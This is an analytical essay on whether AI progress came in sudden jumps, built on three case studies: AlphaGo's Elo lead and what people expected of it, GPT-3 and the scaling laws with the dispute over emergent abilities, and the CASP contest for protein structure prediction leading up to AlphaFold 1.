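DeepMind first trained a 13-layer policy network to imitate human players, using about 30 million positions from the KGS Go server. Training took around three weeks on 50 graphics cards. DeepMind also trained a much cruder model for rollouts. This model predicted only 24.2% of moves correctly, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

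In the next stage, a copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After one day of this training, the network won more than 80% of games against the version trained only by imitation. Without using any search, it also won 85% of games against the Go program Pachi.

The value network was the last to be trained and the hardest. When the team used positions from human games, the network memorised the outcomes, because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore had the stronger policy network play about 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones, so the network had stopped memorising.

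In play, the search chooses at each step the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + u(a), \qquad u(a) \propto \frac{P(a)}{1+N(a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average result of the move so far, $P$ is the probability that the policy network gave it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 40% starts with a large bonus. After nine tries, its bonus has dropped to that of an untried move with a probability of 4%. When the search reaches a new position, it scores it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout.

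(The search used the policy network that imitated people, although the self-trained one was the better player. The team's guess is that people consider a wider range of good moves, which gives a search more to work with.)

The team measured each part's contribution by switching the others off:

| Parts in use, on a single machine | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
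| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |
| Crazy Stone, for comparison | 1,929 |

Without its value network, AlphaGo was close in design to the program that Maddison and colleagues described in 2014, and it rated 487 Elo points above Crazy Stone. The value network added another 474 points. Roughly half of the single-machine version's lead over Crazy Stone therefore came from an approach that had been public for ten months when AlphaGo played its first professional, although removing the parts in a different order would give a different split.

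AlphaGo played that match against Fan Hui, the European champion, from 5 to 9 October 2015. It won the five formal games 5–0 and five faster informal ones 3–2. Against other programs, the single-machine version won 494 of 495 games.

### How far ahead of trend

Estimates of AlphaGo's lead range from a few years to more than a decade, partly because people were discussing different versions of the program.

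Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the Fan Hui version on 27 January 2016, the day the news came out. He said that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, and he credited the observation to the paper. But Silver and colleagues wrote that people had *believed* such a win to be at least a decade away, which is a claim about expectations, not the trend. Their support for it is also weak. Two of the three works they cite date from 2000 and 2002, so a decade counted from either would have ended before AlphaGo played, and the third is a 2014 article in *Wired* magazine.

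A month later, Brundage judged the same version to be perhaps a few years ahead, before accounting for the resources behind it. The largest configuration in the paper used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics cards, while he could find no other Go program that used more than about 36 processors. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project and a big collection of human games. Brundage argues that AlphaGo should be compared with what a large team of experts with a lot of computing power would be expected to achieve, and that on this comparison it isn't clear AlphaGo was ahead at all.

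The 280-card configuration appeared only in a test of how strength grew with hardware. The version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics cards. This makes little difference to the argument, because going from 8 cards to 176 added only 250 points, or just over a year of progress at 200 points a year.

Brundage's better point concerns AlphaGo's results on small machines. With one graphics card it rated 2,181, not far above Crazy Stone, but with two it rated 2,738. That is some 800 points, or four years of progress, above Crazy Stone, with less thinking time per move. Two cards are not a massive computing effort (AlexNet also used two), though training AlphaGo took 50 cards for about a month. The hardware used during play accounts for a year or two of the lead, and the rest came from the networks and from the people and machines that produced them.

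Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects AI progress to be fairly smooth, made his estimates in a written debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021. They concern a much later program, AlphaGo Zero of October 2017. He began with about five years. Then he redid the sum in Elo points, taking AlphaGo Zero to be 3,200 points above the programs of 2012 and the old trend to be 200 points a year. That makes 16 years of progress in five years. He took off at least two more for the extra hardware used during play:

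$$\frac{3200}{200} - 5 - 2 = 9 \text{ years}$$

Programs that play mostly against related programs tend to get inflated ratings, so he lowered this to between seven and nine years, then settled on about ten as his best overall guess.

The calculation appears to contain a mistake that favours his argument. The 3,200 points are the gap between AlphaGo Zero and the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, so only two years had passed, not five. With that correction, the calculation gives 12 years before any discount for inflated ratings.

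Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, list ratings for every version, so one can do the sum for each. The table counts from Crazy Stone's 1,929 points in October 2015 and makes no allowance for hardware. (TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.)

| Version | Date | Hardware in play | Elo | Years ahead at 200 points a year | Years ahead at 100 points a year |
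|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 176 graphics cards | 3,144 | 6 | 12 |
| Beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 9 | 18 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 13 | 28 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 14 | 31 |

The last column is there because of a dispute about using stones to measure progress. Yudkowsky objected that someone could have searched, with hindsight, for a measure that made AlphaGo seem predictable, and that stones might be that measure. Christiano replied, correctly, that the graph of progress in stones dated from before AlphaGo. It comes from Grace's 2013 report. He also explained that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, the number that one stone is worth to a strong amateur.

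But a stone is not worth the same number of Elo points at every level. A Go player posting as gennan, in *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, puts one rank at about 50 points for players around 10 kyu, 100 around 1 dan and 200 around 7 dan. DeepMind's handicap games fit this pattern. Each free move was worth 153 points to Pachi, at 2 dan, and 199 to Crazy Stone, at 6 dan. Gaining a steady stone a year therefore meant that programs gained Elo more slowly when they were weak and faster as they improved. Extrapolating from the most recent programs gives about 200 points a year, which puts the Fan Hui version six years ahead. A straight line in Elo through a longer history might give 100, which would make Yudkowsky's decade correct. The steeper line seems fairer because it describes where programs were in 2015, but the record can't rule out the other.

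At the old rate of 200 rating points a year, no single version of AlphaGo was ten years ahead of the one before it. The first version added six years of progress and AlphaGo Master nearly five. The total passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold only if one adds up two years of DeepMind's results. A wiki page, *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, raises the question of whether there was a jump inside DeepMind itself. These ratings suggest a steep climb of about 1,400 points a year between October 2015 and January 2017, seven times the old rate. People outside DeepMind saw only a few results from that period, months apart.

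The same page quotes Yudkowsky's argument that AlphaGo had many technical forerunners, but that they would not have looked like forerunners on a graph of Go strength. This is right for the 2014 networks, since they were weaker than Crazy Stone, but less true of the programs of late 2015.

AlphaGo Zero also weakened two of Brundage's explanations. It learned only by playing against itself, starting from random moves, so human games can't have been essential. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of self-play it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, using four chips to the older program's 48. The large, expert team remains a possible explanation, and a comparison with chess makes it more plausible.

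In December 2017 DeepMind applied nearly the same method to chess in a program called AlphaZero, which beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, by 64 points to 36 over a hundred games. *truth from zero* (2017) calculates that the gap was only about 100 Elo points, and reports that many people criticized limiting Stockfish to a fixed minute per move. Chess programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, by Grace's figures, so the method put chess about two years ahead, compared with 14 years for Go. Christiano thinks the jump was larger in Go because very few people had been working seriously on it.

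### What people expected

People usually cite the *Wired* article as evidence that experts thought Go was safe from computers. Coulom, who knew as much about Go programs as anyone, suggested in it that a program's win over top players was about ten years off, and the article added that even this might be too optimistic. Nearly all programmers expected computers to win eventually, but many Go players weren't sure that computers ever would.

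If Coulom meant that a program had a 50% chance of winning within ten years, with the same chance each year, then he gave a win within two years a probability of about 13%, and AlphaGo's victory carried about 3 bits of surprise for him. He was speaking to a journalist, and this is a generous interpretation of his remark.

Other experts were less pessimistic. At a conference in early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Around the same time, a gathering of game-AI specialists generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar organization could speed up progress. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play in 2015. Brundage counts this prediction as one year off. *Time for AI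 to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, which would make it two years off.

The trend Yamashita extended soon slowed, though, and Brundage thinks that a new extrapolation in early 2015 would have given a later date. So Yamashita's forecast was nearly right partly because a jump made up for a slowdown it had missed. Brundage doubts that the update would have put the date ten or more years away, and he is probably right, since the best programs were only a few stones weaker than the top professionals.

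Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, had a question on whether a program would beat a top human player during 2016. These are the only numerical probabilities from before the match with Lee Sedol that can be turned into bits:

| Forecast | Probability | Surprise when it happened |
|---|---|---|
| A program beats a top player in 2016, before the Fan Hui news | about 30% | 1.7 bits |
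| The same question, after the Fan Hui news | about 90% | 0.15 bits |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol in March | 64% | 0.64 bits |

At 0.64 bits, the result of the Seoul match should not have astonished anyone who relied on Metaculus. Most of the surprise had already come in January, with a match that few people outside Go and AI remember. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had hinted at progress in Go before the question opened, and we cannot know how much lower the 30% forecast would have been without that hint.

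DeepMind's team left no estimate of AlphaGo's chances against Lee. But its paper, submitted in November 2015, describes AlphaGo as playing at the level of the strongest human players, months before the program had played one. Like the AlexNet team, DeepMind's team could test its program privately as often as it liked, and by February it knew how the current version did against the October version. Brundage, who had no such access, took Hassabis's confidence as a sign that the results were good. He also extended DeepMind's own graph of strength against hardware to the longer thinking times planned for Seoul. The line reached about 3,500, roughly Lee's level, and he concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning.

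Lee said, based on the October games, that he could beat AlphaGo, and he was almost certainly right about that version. A player rated 3,500 should win 89% of games against one rated 3,144, and about 99% of five-game matches. But by March AlphaGo had gained nearly 600 points in five months, a gain that would have taken three years at the old rate. The exact gain is uncertain because the March rating is based partly on the match itself. Lee wrongly assumed that the program would stay near the strength he had seen, and the evidence against this was available only within DeepMind.

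### How people responded

Experts reacted as soon as the Fan Hui result came out. In comments collected by Brundage, the president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength", and the AI researchers Francesca Rossi, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman called it important, impressive and significant. They praised the result but did not sound shocked. Yudkowsky was more alarmed, and took it as a sign that the time left before much more powerful AI might be short.

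Go programmers had less to change, because the leading ones were already using neural networks when they heard of AlphaGo. Facebook's program was offline by the end of February 2016. Fan Hui went to work for DeepMind and helped prepare AlphaGo for its next opponent.

The Seoul match in March 2016 brought AlphaGo to public attention, and Taylor (2016), in *The Concept of 'Cat Face'*, says that tens of millions of people watched it live on the internet. Lee's one win, in the fourth game, left some hope that strong players could find weaknesses in the program. In January 2017 AlphaGo Master played top professionals online and won all 60 games. Early that year Brundage gave a 90% chance that no human would beat AlphaGo in 2017. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he thought this prediction had been too easy, though Lee's win had made it seem harder at the time. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke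 Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world.

In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero impressed some researchers more than the famous match had. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence that programs that learn by trial and error can do much better than those that rely on human expertise.

Governments also reacted. On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game in Seoul, South Korea announced about a trillion won (some $860 million) in AI funding over five years. The timing leaves little doubt that the match prompted the announcement. China's State Council published a national AI plan in July 2017, two months after Ke Jie's defeat. A national plan takes longer than two months to write, so his defeat can at most have contributed to it.

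## 2018 to 2022: GPT-3

A language model like GPT-3 predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. If the token that actually came next had probability $p$, the model's loss on it is $-\ln p$, and training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is the formula for surprisal, so the loss is the average surprisal of the text under the model's own probabilities. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

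$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{average loss}}$$

A model with a perplexity of 20 predicts as well as one that always narrows the next word to 20 equally likely candidates. Nobody has to label the training text, because the right answer is the next word, so a developer can train on a large part of the web.

OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, had about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). To use such a model for a task, researchers at the time fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on thousands of examples of that task. GPT-2, in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could attempt some tasks without fine-tuning. It could translate a little between French and English, although OpenAI had tried to remove non-English text from its training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

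But GPT-2 was usually bad at these tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that GPT-2 correctly answered 4% of the questions in one general-knowledge test. On CoQA, a reading-comprehension test, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned model. GPT-2 was a precursor, but a careful observer could easily have read those scores as a reason to keep fine-tuning.

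### The scaling laws

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described what happened to the loss when they trained models of many sizes, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. With enough data and training, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

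The loss followed similar laws for the amount of data (with an exponent of 0.095) and for computing power (0.050). When OpenAI's researchers kept a network's size fixed but made it deeper and narrower or shallower and wider, the loss changed by only a few percent.

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95. GPT-3 was to have about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and $117^{-0.076}$ is 0.70, so the law implies a loss 30% lower. In absolute terms the loss goes from 2.30 to 1.60, and the perplexity per token from about 10 to about 5. (The formula assumes that training continues until the model stops improving. OpenAI stopped GPT-3 earlier, as the same paper recommends, which leaves the loss slightly higher.)

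### What GPT-3 could do

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, compared with 17 billion for the largest earlier model of its kind, Microsoft's Turing-NLG. The design was nearly the same as GPT-2's. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, each on the same number of tokens, 300 billion.

Brown and colleagues tested the models without changing any of their parameters. They mainly used few-shot learning, which usually meant putting 10 to 100 worked examples in a prompt that could hold about 1,400 words.

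| Test | Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| StoryCloze | Choose the right ending for a story | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| HellaSwag | Choose the right ending for a description | 79.3% | 85.6% |
| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Natural Questions | Answer more detailed factual questions | 29.9% | 44.5% |

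GPT-3 scored below the earlier record on four of these six tests. On every test except LAMBADA, that record belonged to a model fine-tuned for the task. The system with the records on the three tests of factual questions could also search 21 million documents. It was remarkable that one model with a few examples in its prompt came close to these records.

The LAMBADA score overstates the effect of size. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples in the prompt. The other ten points came from presenting the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, which showed that the answer had to be a single word. With that format, even the 2.7-billion-parameter version beat Turing-NLG, which was six times larger.

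OpenAI also made up tests that were unlikely to appear on the web. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly, but got only 80.2% of three-digit sums right and about a quarter of four-digit ones. It could unscramble many words but couldn't reverse words. About 80 people tried to tell its short news articles from real ones and were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another, all the smaller versions did no better than chance, and GPT-3 did only somewhat better.

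### The dispute over the size of the jump

GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier model of its kind, but models were already growing quickly. From the first GPT in mid-2018 to Turing-NLG in February 2020, the record size rose from about 100 million parameters to 17 billion, doubling every 2.7 months. At that rate, the next tenfold increase would have taken about nine months. It took three and a half, so GPT-3 arrived roughly half a year ahead of the trend in size. The jump in computing power was smaller still. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the independent writer Gwern Branwen began in 2020, compares OpenAI's estimates and finds that training GPT-3 took only about twice as much computation as training AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

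In November 2021, in a discussion that followed the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, the forecaster Matthew Barnett looked at GPT-3's performance rather than its size and computation. He plotted the best perplexity over time on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. GPT-2 had scored 35.8 without fine-tuning, and GPT-3 scored 20.5. Barnett judged that ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's score in another one or two years. He called GPT-3 a discontinuity, but not a very shocking one, and suggested that it had attracted so much attention because OpenAI was good at marketing, though he soon took back the word "marketing".

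Gwern replied that OpenAI had done almost no marketing, and that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its score on the Penn Treebank. People cared because it could learn a task from a prompt and write passable code, and nobody can tell from a model's perplexity that it will be able to do these things. He asked whether the graph could show at what perplexity a model would be able to hack computers or pay for its own development. He also asked whether anyone in 2018 had predicted few-shot learning at GPT-3's size, and nobody in the discussion could name anyone who had.

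Gwern also objected to treating a continued trend as unsurprising. In his view, a long, smooth curve is made of many S-shaped ones, each of which flattens out, and the trend continues only if somebody finds the next method in time. Go programs that relied on tree search alone had stalled below the level of the best human players. Many people had expected language models to stall too, so it was surprising that they kept improving.

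Barnett answered that he was making a point about predictability and had never said GPT-3 was dull. He accepted that some abilities, such as arithmetic, might appear abruptly, but expected most measures of usefulness to follow perplexity fairly closely. He cited a Google study of chatbots in which people rated the replies as more sensible and specific as perplexity fell, in almost a straight line. He also found it suspicious that the quantities that supposedly jumped were always hard to measure. And the lack of predictions counts against a theory only if its supporters had tried to make some.

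Christiano answered that Gwern was attacking a practice few people follow. Forecasters who care about a task usually extrapolate scores on that task rather than inferring them from perplexity. He offered to make predictions about benchmarks, revenue or jobs, and doubted that his critics could do better on any of them. He agreed that GPT-3 mattered because the trends had continued where pessimists expected them to break, but he thought this was a success for people who extrapolate trends.

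Gwern's own essay supports Christiano on this point. In it he extrapolated the scores on individual tests and estimated that models with about 10 trillion parameters would solve many of them, including a hard test of common sense. But this method only works for a task that someone has already turned into a test, and few people had thought of scoring few-shot learning before GPT-2. On CoQA, which allows a rough comparison, GPT-2 scored 55 and GPT-3 scored 81.5 without any examples. GPT-2's score is the only earlier one, though, so we can't calculate a past rate of progress or say how many years early GPT-3's score came.

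Barnett is probably right about perplexity, and Gwern is right that people could not tell from the perplexity trend what GPT-3 would be able to do.

### Smooth measures and abrupt abilities

A language model's loss can improve smoothly while particular abilities appear abruptly. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare this with the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any one day. The loss is an average over everything people write about. Three-digit addition is a tiny part of that, so a model's performance at it can change a great deal without visibly moving the average.

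Addition is their clearest example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right and the full model 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on a broad four-choice exam. Its versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, barely better than guessing, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

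In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called such abilities emergent, meaning that larger models have them but smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. They listed 137 examples. But Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's scores on most tasks improved fairly smoothly with model size, and its scores on trivia questions very smoothly.

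Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come from the scoring. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, and errors in different digits are independent, it gets a three-digit answer right with probability $p^3$. Applying this in reverse to GPT-3's scores (and ignoring the fact that some of the answers have four digits) gives:

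| Parameters | Whole sums right | Implied share of digits right |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The share of digits right rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models, and by about 13 per doubling between the second and third, so this measure shows no sudden jump. The jump also looks abrupt partly because OpenAI trained no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the effect of the scoring method by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, which made the curves much smoother. They also used more test questions and found that small models that had seemed to score zero were slightly better than chance.

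One reply is that the harsh score is often the one that matters, since a person adding up a bill can't use a total with one wrong digit. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the right answer is 9724. The partial-credit score counts only one token as wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also object to the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues used in their survey of benchmark tasks, which counted a task as emergent only if the range of its scores was more than 100 times the typical step between models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5.

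This reply is a reason to think the jumps mattered, but not that they were unpredictable. If the share of correct digits rises smoothly, someone who had tracked it could have predicted that models would get whole sums right. So if the artefact argument holds, forecasters can learn from it what to measure, but only for tasks they have thought of.

Other replies cite jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. Wei and colleagues had already found a few, including in translation from French and a task about the periodic table. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers at a given difficulty. This shows that a real threshold can exist, but the need for more layers probably doesn't explain GPT-3's arithmetic, since the 13-billion-parameter version already had 40.

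In 2024, Du and colleagues trained models of three sizes and tested them repeatedly during training. Berti and colleagues report that scores on several tests stayed near chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, after which the scores rose. This level was about the same for all three sizes, and finer-grained scoring did not remove the effect. These thresholds are the sort of thing Gwern had asked for, but they were identified only after the fact, four years after GPT-3. They may not transfer well, since Elhady and colleagues (2025) found two models with the same perplexity and very different abilities.

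### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies suggest that the choice between "real" and "artefact" is too simple. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who trained between 200 and 250 small networks at each size, identical except for their random starting points. Near the critical size, each network tended either to learn the task or to fail, while the share that learned it rose smoothly with size. Luck may therefore partly determine whether a laboratory sees a sharp jump or a gentle slope if it can afford only one training run at each size, as was the case for OpenAI with GPT-3.

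Sun and Wang (2025) looked at thousands of published models instead and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Their curves combine models of many designs, so averaging would hide a jump that comes at a different size in each family. By contrast, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures shift abruptly at the same point, which the choice of scoring method can't easily explain.

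In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) approach emergence through complexity science. According to Berti and colleagues' summary, they argue that a curve of scores cannot show whether an ability is emergent. Researchers would have to find a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the ability, and for most of the 137 examples nobody has looked for one.

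In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested. Prediction has improved somewhat. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual method of fitting an S-shaped curve. But the method needs those earlier scores, and accuracy improved steadily with scale on some tasks, levelled off on some and got worse on others.

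### What people expected

OpenAI's researchers left a better record of their expectations than the AlexNet and AlphaGo teams. Kaplan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on GPT-3, wrote that their results "strongly suggest" larger models would keep improving, but they did not know what form the improvement would take. They warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide what looked like qualitative changes in ability, just as smooth economic growth does not show which technologies are behind it. Before reporting their results, Brown and colleagues called it plausible that few-shot learning would improve strongly with model size.

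The insiders had a numerical forecast for the loss but only a hopeful guess about abilities. Even the forecast was less secure than it looks now. The scaling laws for data and computing power contradict each other if extended far enough, and Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the trend must break by about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). They thought this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, so the trend could have broken before GPT-3 reached the 3,640 petaflop/s-days it used. OpenAI spent several million dollars on the training run even though its own researchers' analysis left this possibility open. The loss followed the trend, with at most a slight departure.

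The sceptics also had evidence. In April 2020, a month before GPT-3, *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) argued that a model can't learn everything about meaning from text alone and would also need perception, action and social contact. It cited the LAMBADA benchmark, where doubling the size of the largest model had gained only 1.5 points. Brown and colleagues quote an early version of the paper, which concluded that more hardware and data "is not the path forward". A version revised after GPT-3 concedes that further scaling will bring gains but maintains that the rate of improvement is falling quickly.

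The LAMBADA scores don't support that. Going from 17 to 175 billion parameters, about 3.4 doublings, raised the score without examples from 68.0% to 76.2%, or 2.4 points per doubling, compared with 1.5 before. The models came from different laboratories, so the difference could be noise, but nothing in it suggests a slowdown. The mistake doesn't affect the broader argument about meaning, which doesn't depend on the slope.

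Gwern, who was more sympathetic to scaling than most, was also surprised. He had expected a model closer to 100 billion parameters, and had thought the results of other large models showed that the gains from scaling were starting to diminish.

Forecasters on Metaculus had predicted more progress on a related measure than was officially recorded, mostly because of a fault in the question. In Metaculus' *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019?*, 33 of them predicted a best score of 39.6 for that year, and the official result was 50.1 (lower is better). GPT-2 had already reached 35.8 in 2019, but its score evidently didn't count under the rules. A later question shows how little attention the measure got after that. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model*, asked about the end of 2024. The 18 forecasters predicted 19.9, barely better than GPT-3, and Metaculus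 annulled the question.

In early 2020, Metaculus forecasters had also expected models to grow much larger. But no one seems to have recorded a probability that a model would learn new tasks from its prompt, so there is no measure of surprise to compare with the 0.64 bits for AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol.

### The delayed response

The first reaction to GPT-3 was muted. OpenAI published the paper without a blog post or tweet, and in an essay written soon afterwards, Gwern described little interest from researchers and many dismissive comments. He thought this was partly because the standard benchmark scores in the paper gave readers no reason to expect that the model could write jokes or programming tutorials.

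People had to try GPT-3 to see this, and in June 2020 OpenAI began to let selected users do so through an interface for programmers. Public interest followed, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, gives July 2020 as the month in which OpenAI "unveiled" GPT-3, two months after the paper. Ganguli and colleagues mention AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players discovered that they could steer it into talking about anything. In February 2021, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reported on a discussion among researchers, who found it remarkable that such abilities had come from scale alone.

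Gwern had predicted that few organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, much less start an arms race. Within about a year this was wrong. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a memo on the research by Ganguli and colleagues, lists nine rival models of at least 137 billion parameters by January 2022:

- **China:** Huawei's PanGu, Inspur's Yuan 1.0 and Baidu's Ernie 3.0 Titan
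- **United States:** Google's FLAN and LaMDA, and Megatron-Turing from Microsoft and Nvidia, the largest at 530 billion
- **United Kingdom and United States:** DeepMind's Gopher
- **South Korea:** Naver's HyperCLOVA
- **Israel:** AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1

Vision researchers had also needed about a year to catch up with AlexNet, but they could do it with two graphics cards, whereas a rival to GPT-3 cost millions of dollars. Ganguli and colleagues think scaling laws made such spending easier to justify, since a company could estimate in advance how good a model its money would buy. Universities couldn't afford to spend as much. The largest language models that anyone could download for free in early 2022 had between 6 and 20 billion parameters.

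Most people hadn't heard of this work until after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI put ChatGPT on a free website, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper. More than a million people signed up within five days. ChatGPT ran on a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow plain instructions, using examples written by people and human ratings of its answers. Users no longer needed to write a prompt full of worked examples or know how to program.

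The public reaction to ChatGPT was partly a delayed reaction to GPT-3, since selected users had been able to try many of the same abilities since mid-2020. But the model had also improved since then, and it had become free and much easier to use. All of these changes reached the public on the same day, so the timing of the reaction can't show how much each contributed.

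## 2018 to 2024: AlphaFold and protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The order of the amino acids determines the shape the chain folds into. Biologists can read the order cheaply from a gene, but finding the shape in a laboratory often takes years, so researchers have tried for half a century to compute the shape from the order.

By the early 1990s several groups believed they were close to solving protein structure prediction. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) says that some of the reported successes may have involved proteins whose shapes the researchers already knew. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up CASP to rule this out. Every two years, the organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures a laboratory has just found, or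 is about to find, but has not made public. Competing groups usually have three weeks to send in predictions, and automatic servers have three days. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures, without knowing which group made which.

The main score, GDT_TS, uses one carbon atom from each amino acid. Software lays the predicted chain over the real one and finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their proper places. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and bonded atoms in a protein are one to two ångströms apart.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

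$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

A prediction with 40% of its atoms within 1 ångström, 65% within 2, 85% within 4 and 90% within 8 scores 70. Researchers read the scale roughly like this:

| GDT_TS | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 20 | No better than a random shape |
| 50 | The overall fold is right |
| 70 | The path of the chain is accurate locally as well as overall |
| 90 | Nearly all the details are right, and the prediction rivals a laboratory structure |

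A score of 100 is practically out of reach, because laboratory structures contain errors too. Earlier rounds had led the organisers to expect a limit of about 90, according to their report on the 2020 contest, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

### AlphaFold 1

When a new protein resembles one with a known structure, a program can use the known structure as a template. The hard targets have no such template, and in the first contest, predictions for them were essentially random. Predictions improved over the next few rounds, but according to Lupas and colleagues, overall progress largely stopped after 2002 and did not resume until 2016. Crow reports in *Go with the fold* that researchers were close to abandoning the contest before 2014.

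Progress resumed thanks to an idea from the 1990s. Most proteins have relatives in other species, and researchers can line up their sequences so that corresponding amino acids share a column. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* (2020), a doctoral student's report from the conference, gives the example of a negatively charged amino acid next to a positively charged one. If the first becomes positive, the protein may no longer fold unless the second becomes negative. Columns that change together therefore suggest which parts of the chain touch. Better statistical methods made these guesses more reliable from around 2010, and neural networks later improved on those methods.

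DeepMind entered for the first time in 2018. For each pair of amino acids, AlphaFold 1 used a convolutional network to give a probability to every possible distance between them. It then looked for the shape whose distances were, taken together, the most probable. Leaving out some corrections, this means minimising

$$E = -\sum_{i<j} \ln p_{ij}(d_{ij})$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between amino acids $i$ and $j$ in a candidate shape and $p_{ij}$ is the network's probability for that distance. Each term is a surprisal, so the program was looking for the least surprising shape. Jinbo Xu, an academic researcher, had published a similar method a few weeks before the results, but his program kept only the likeliest distance for each pair and discarded the other probabilities.

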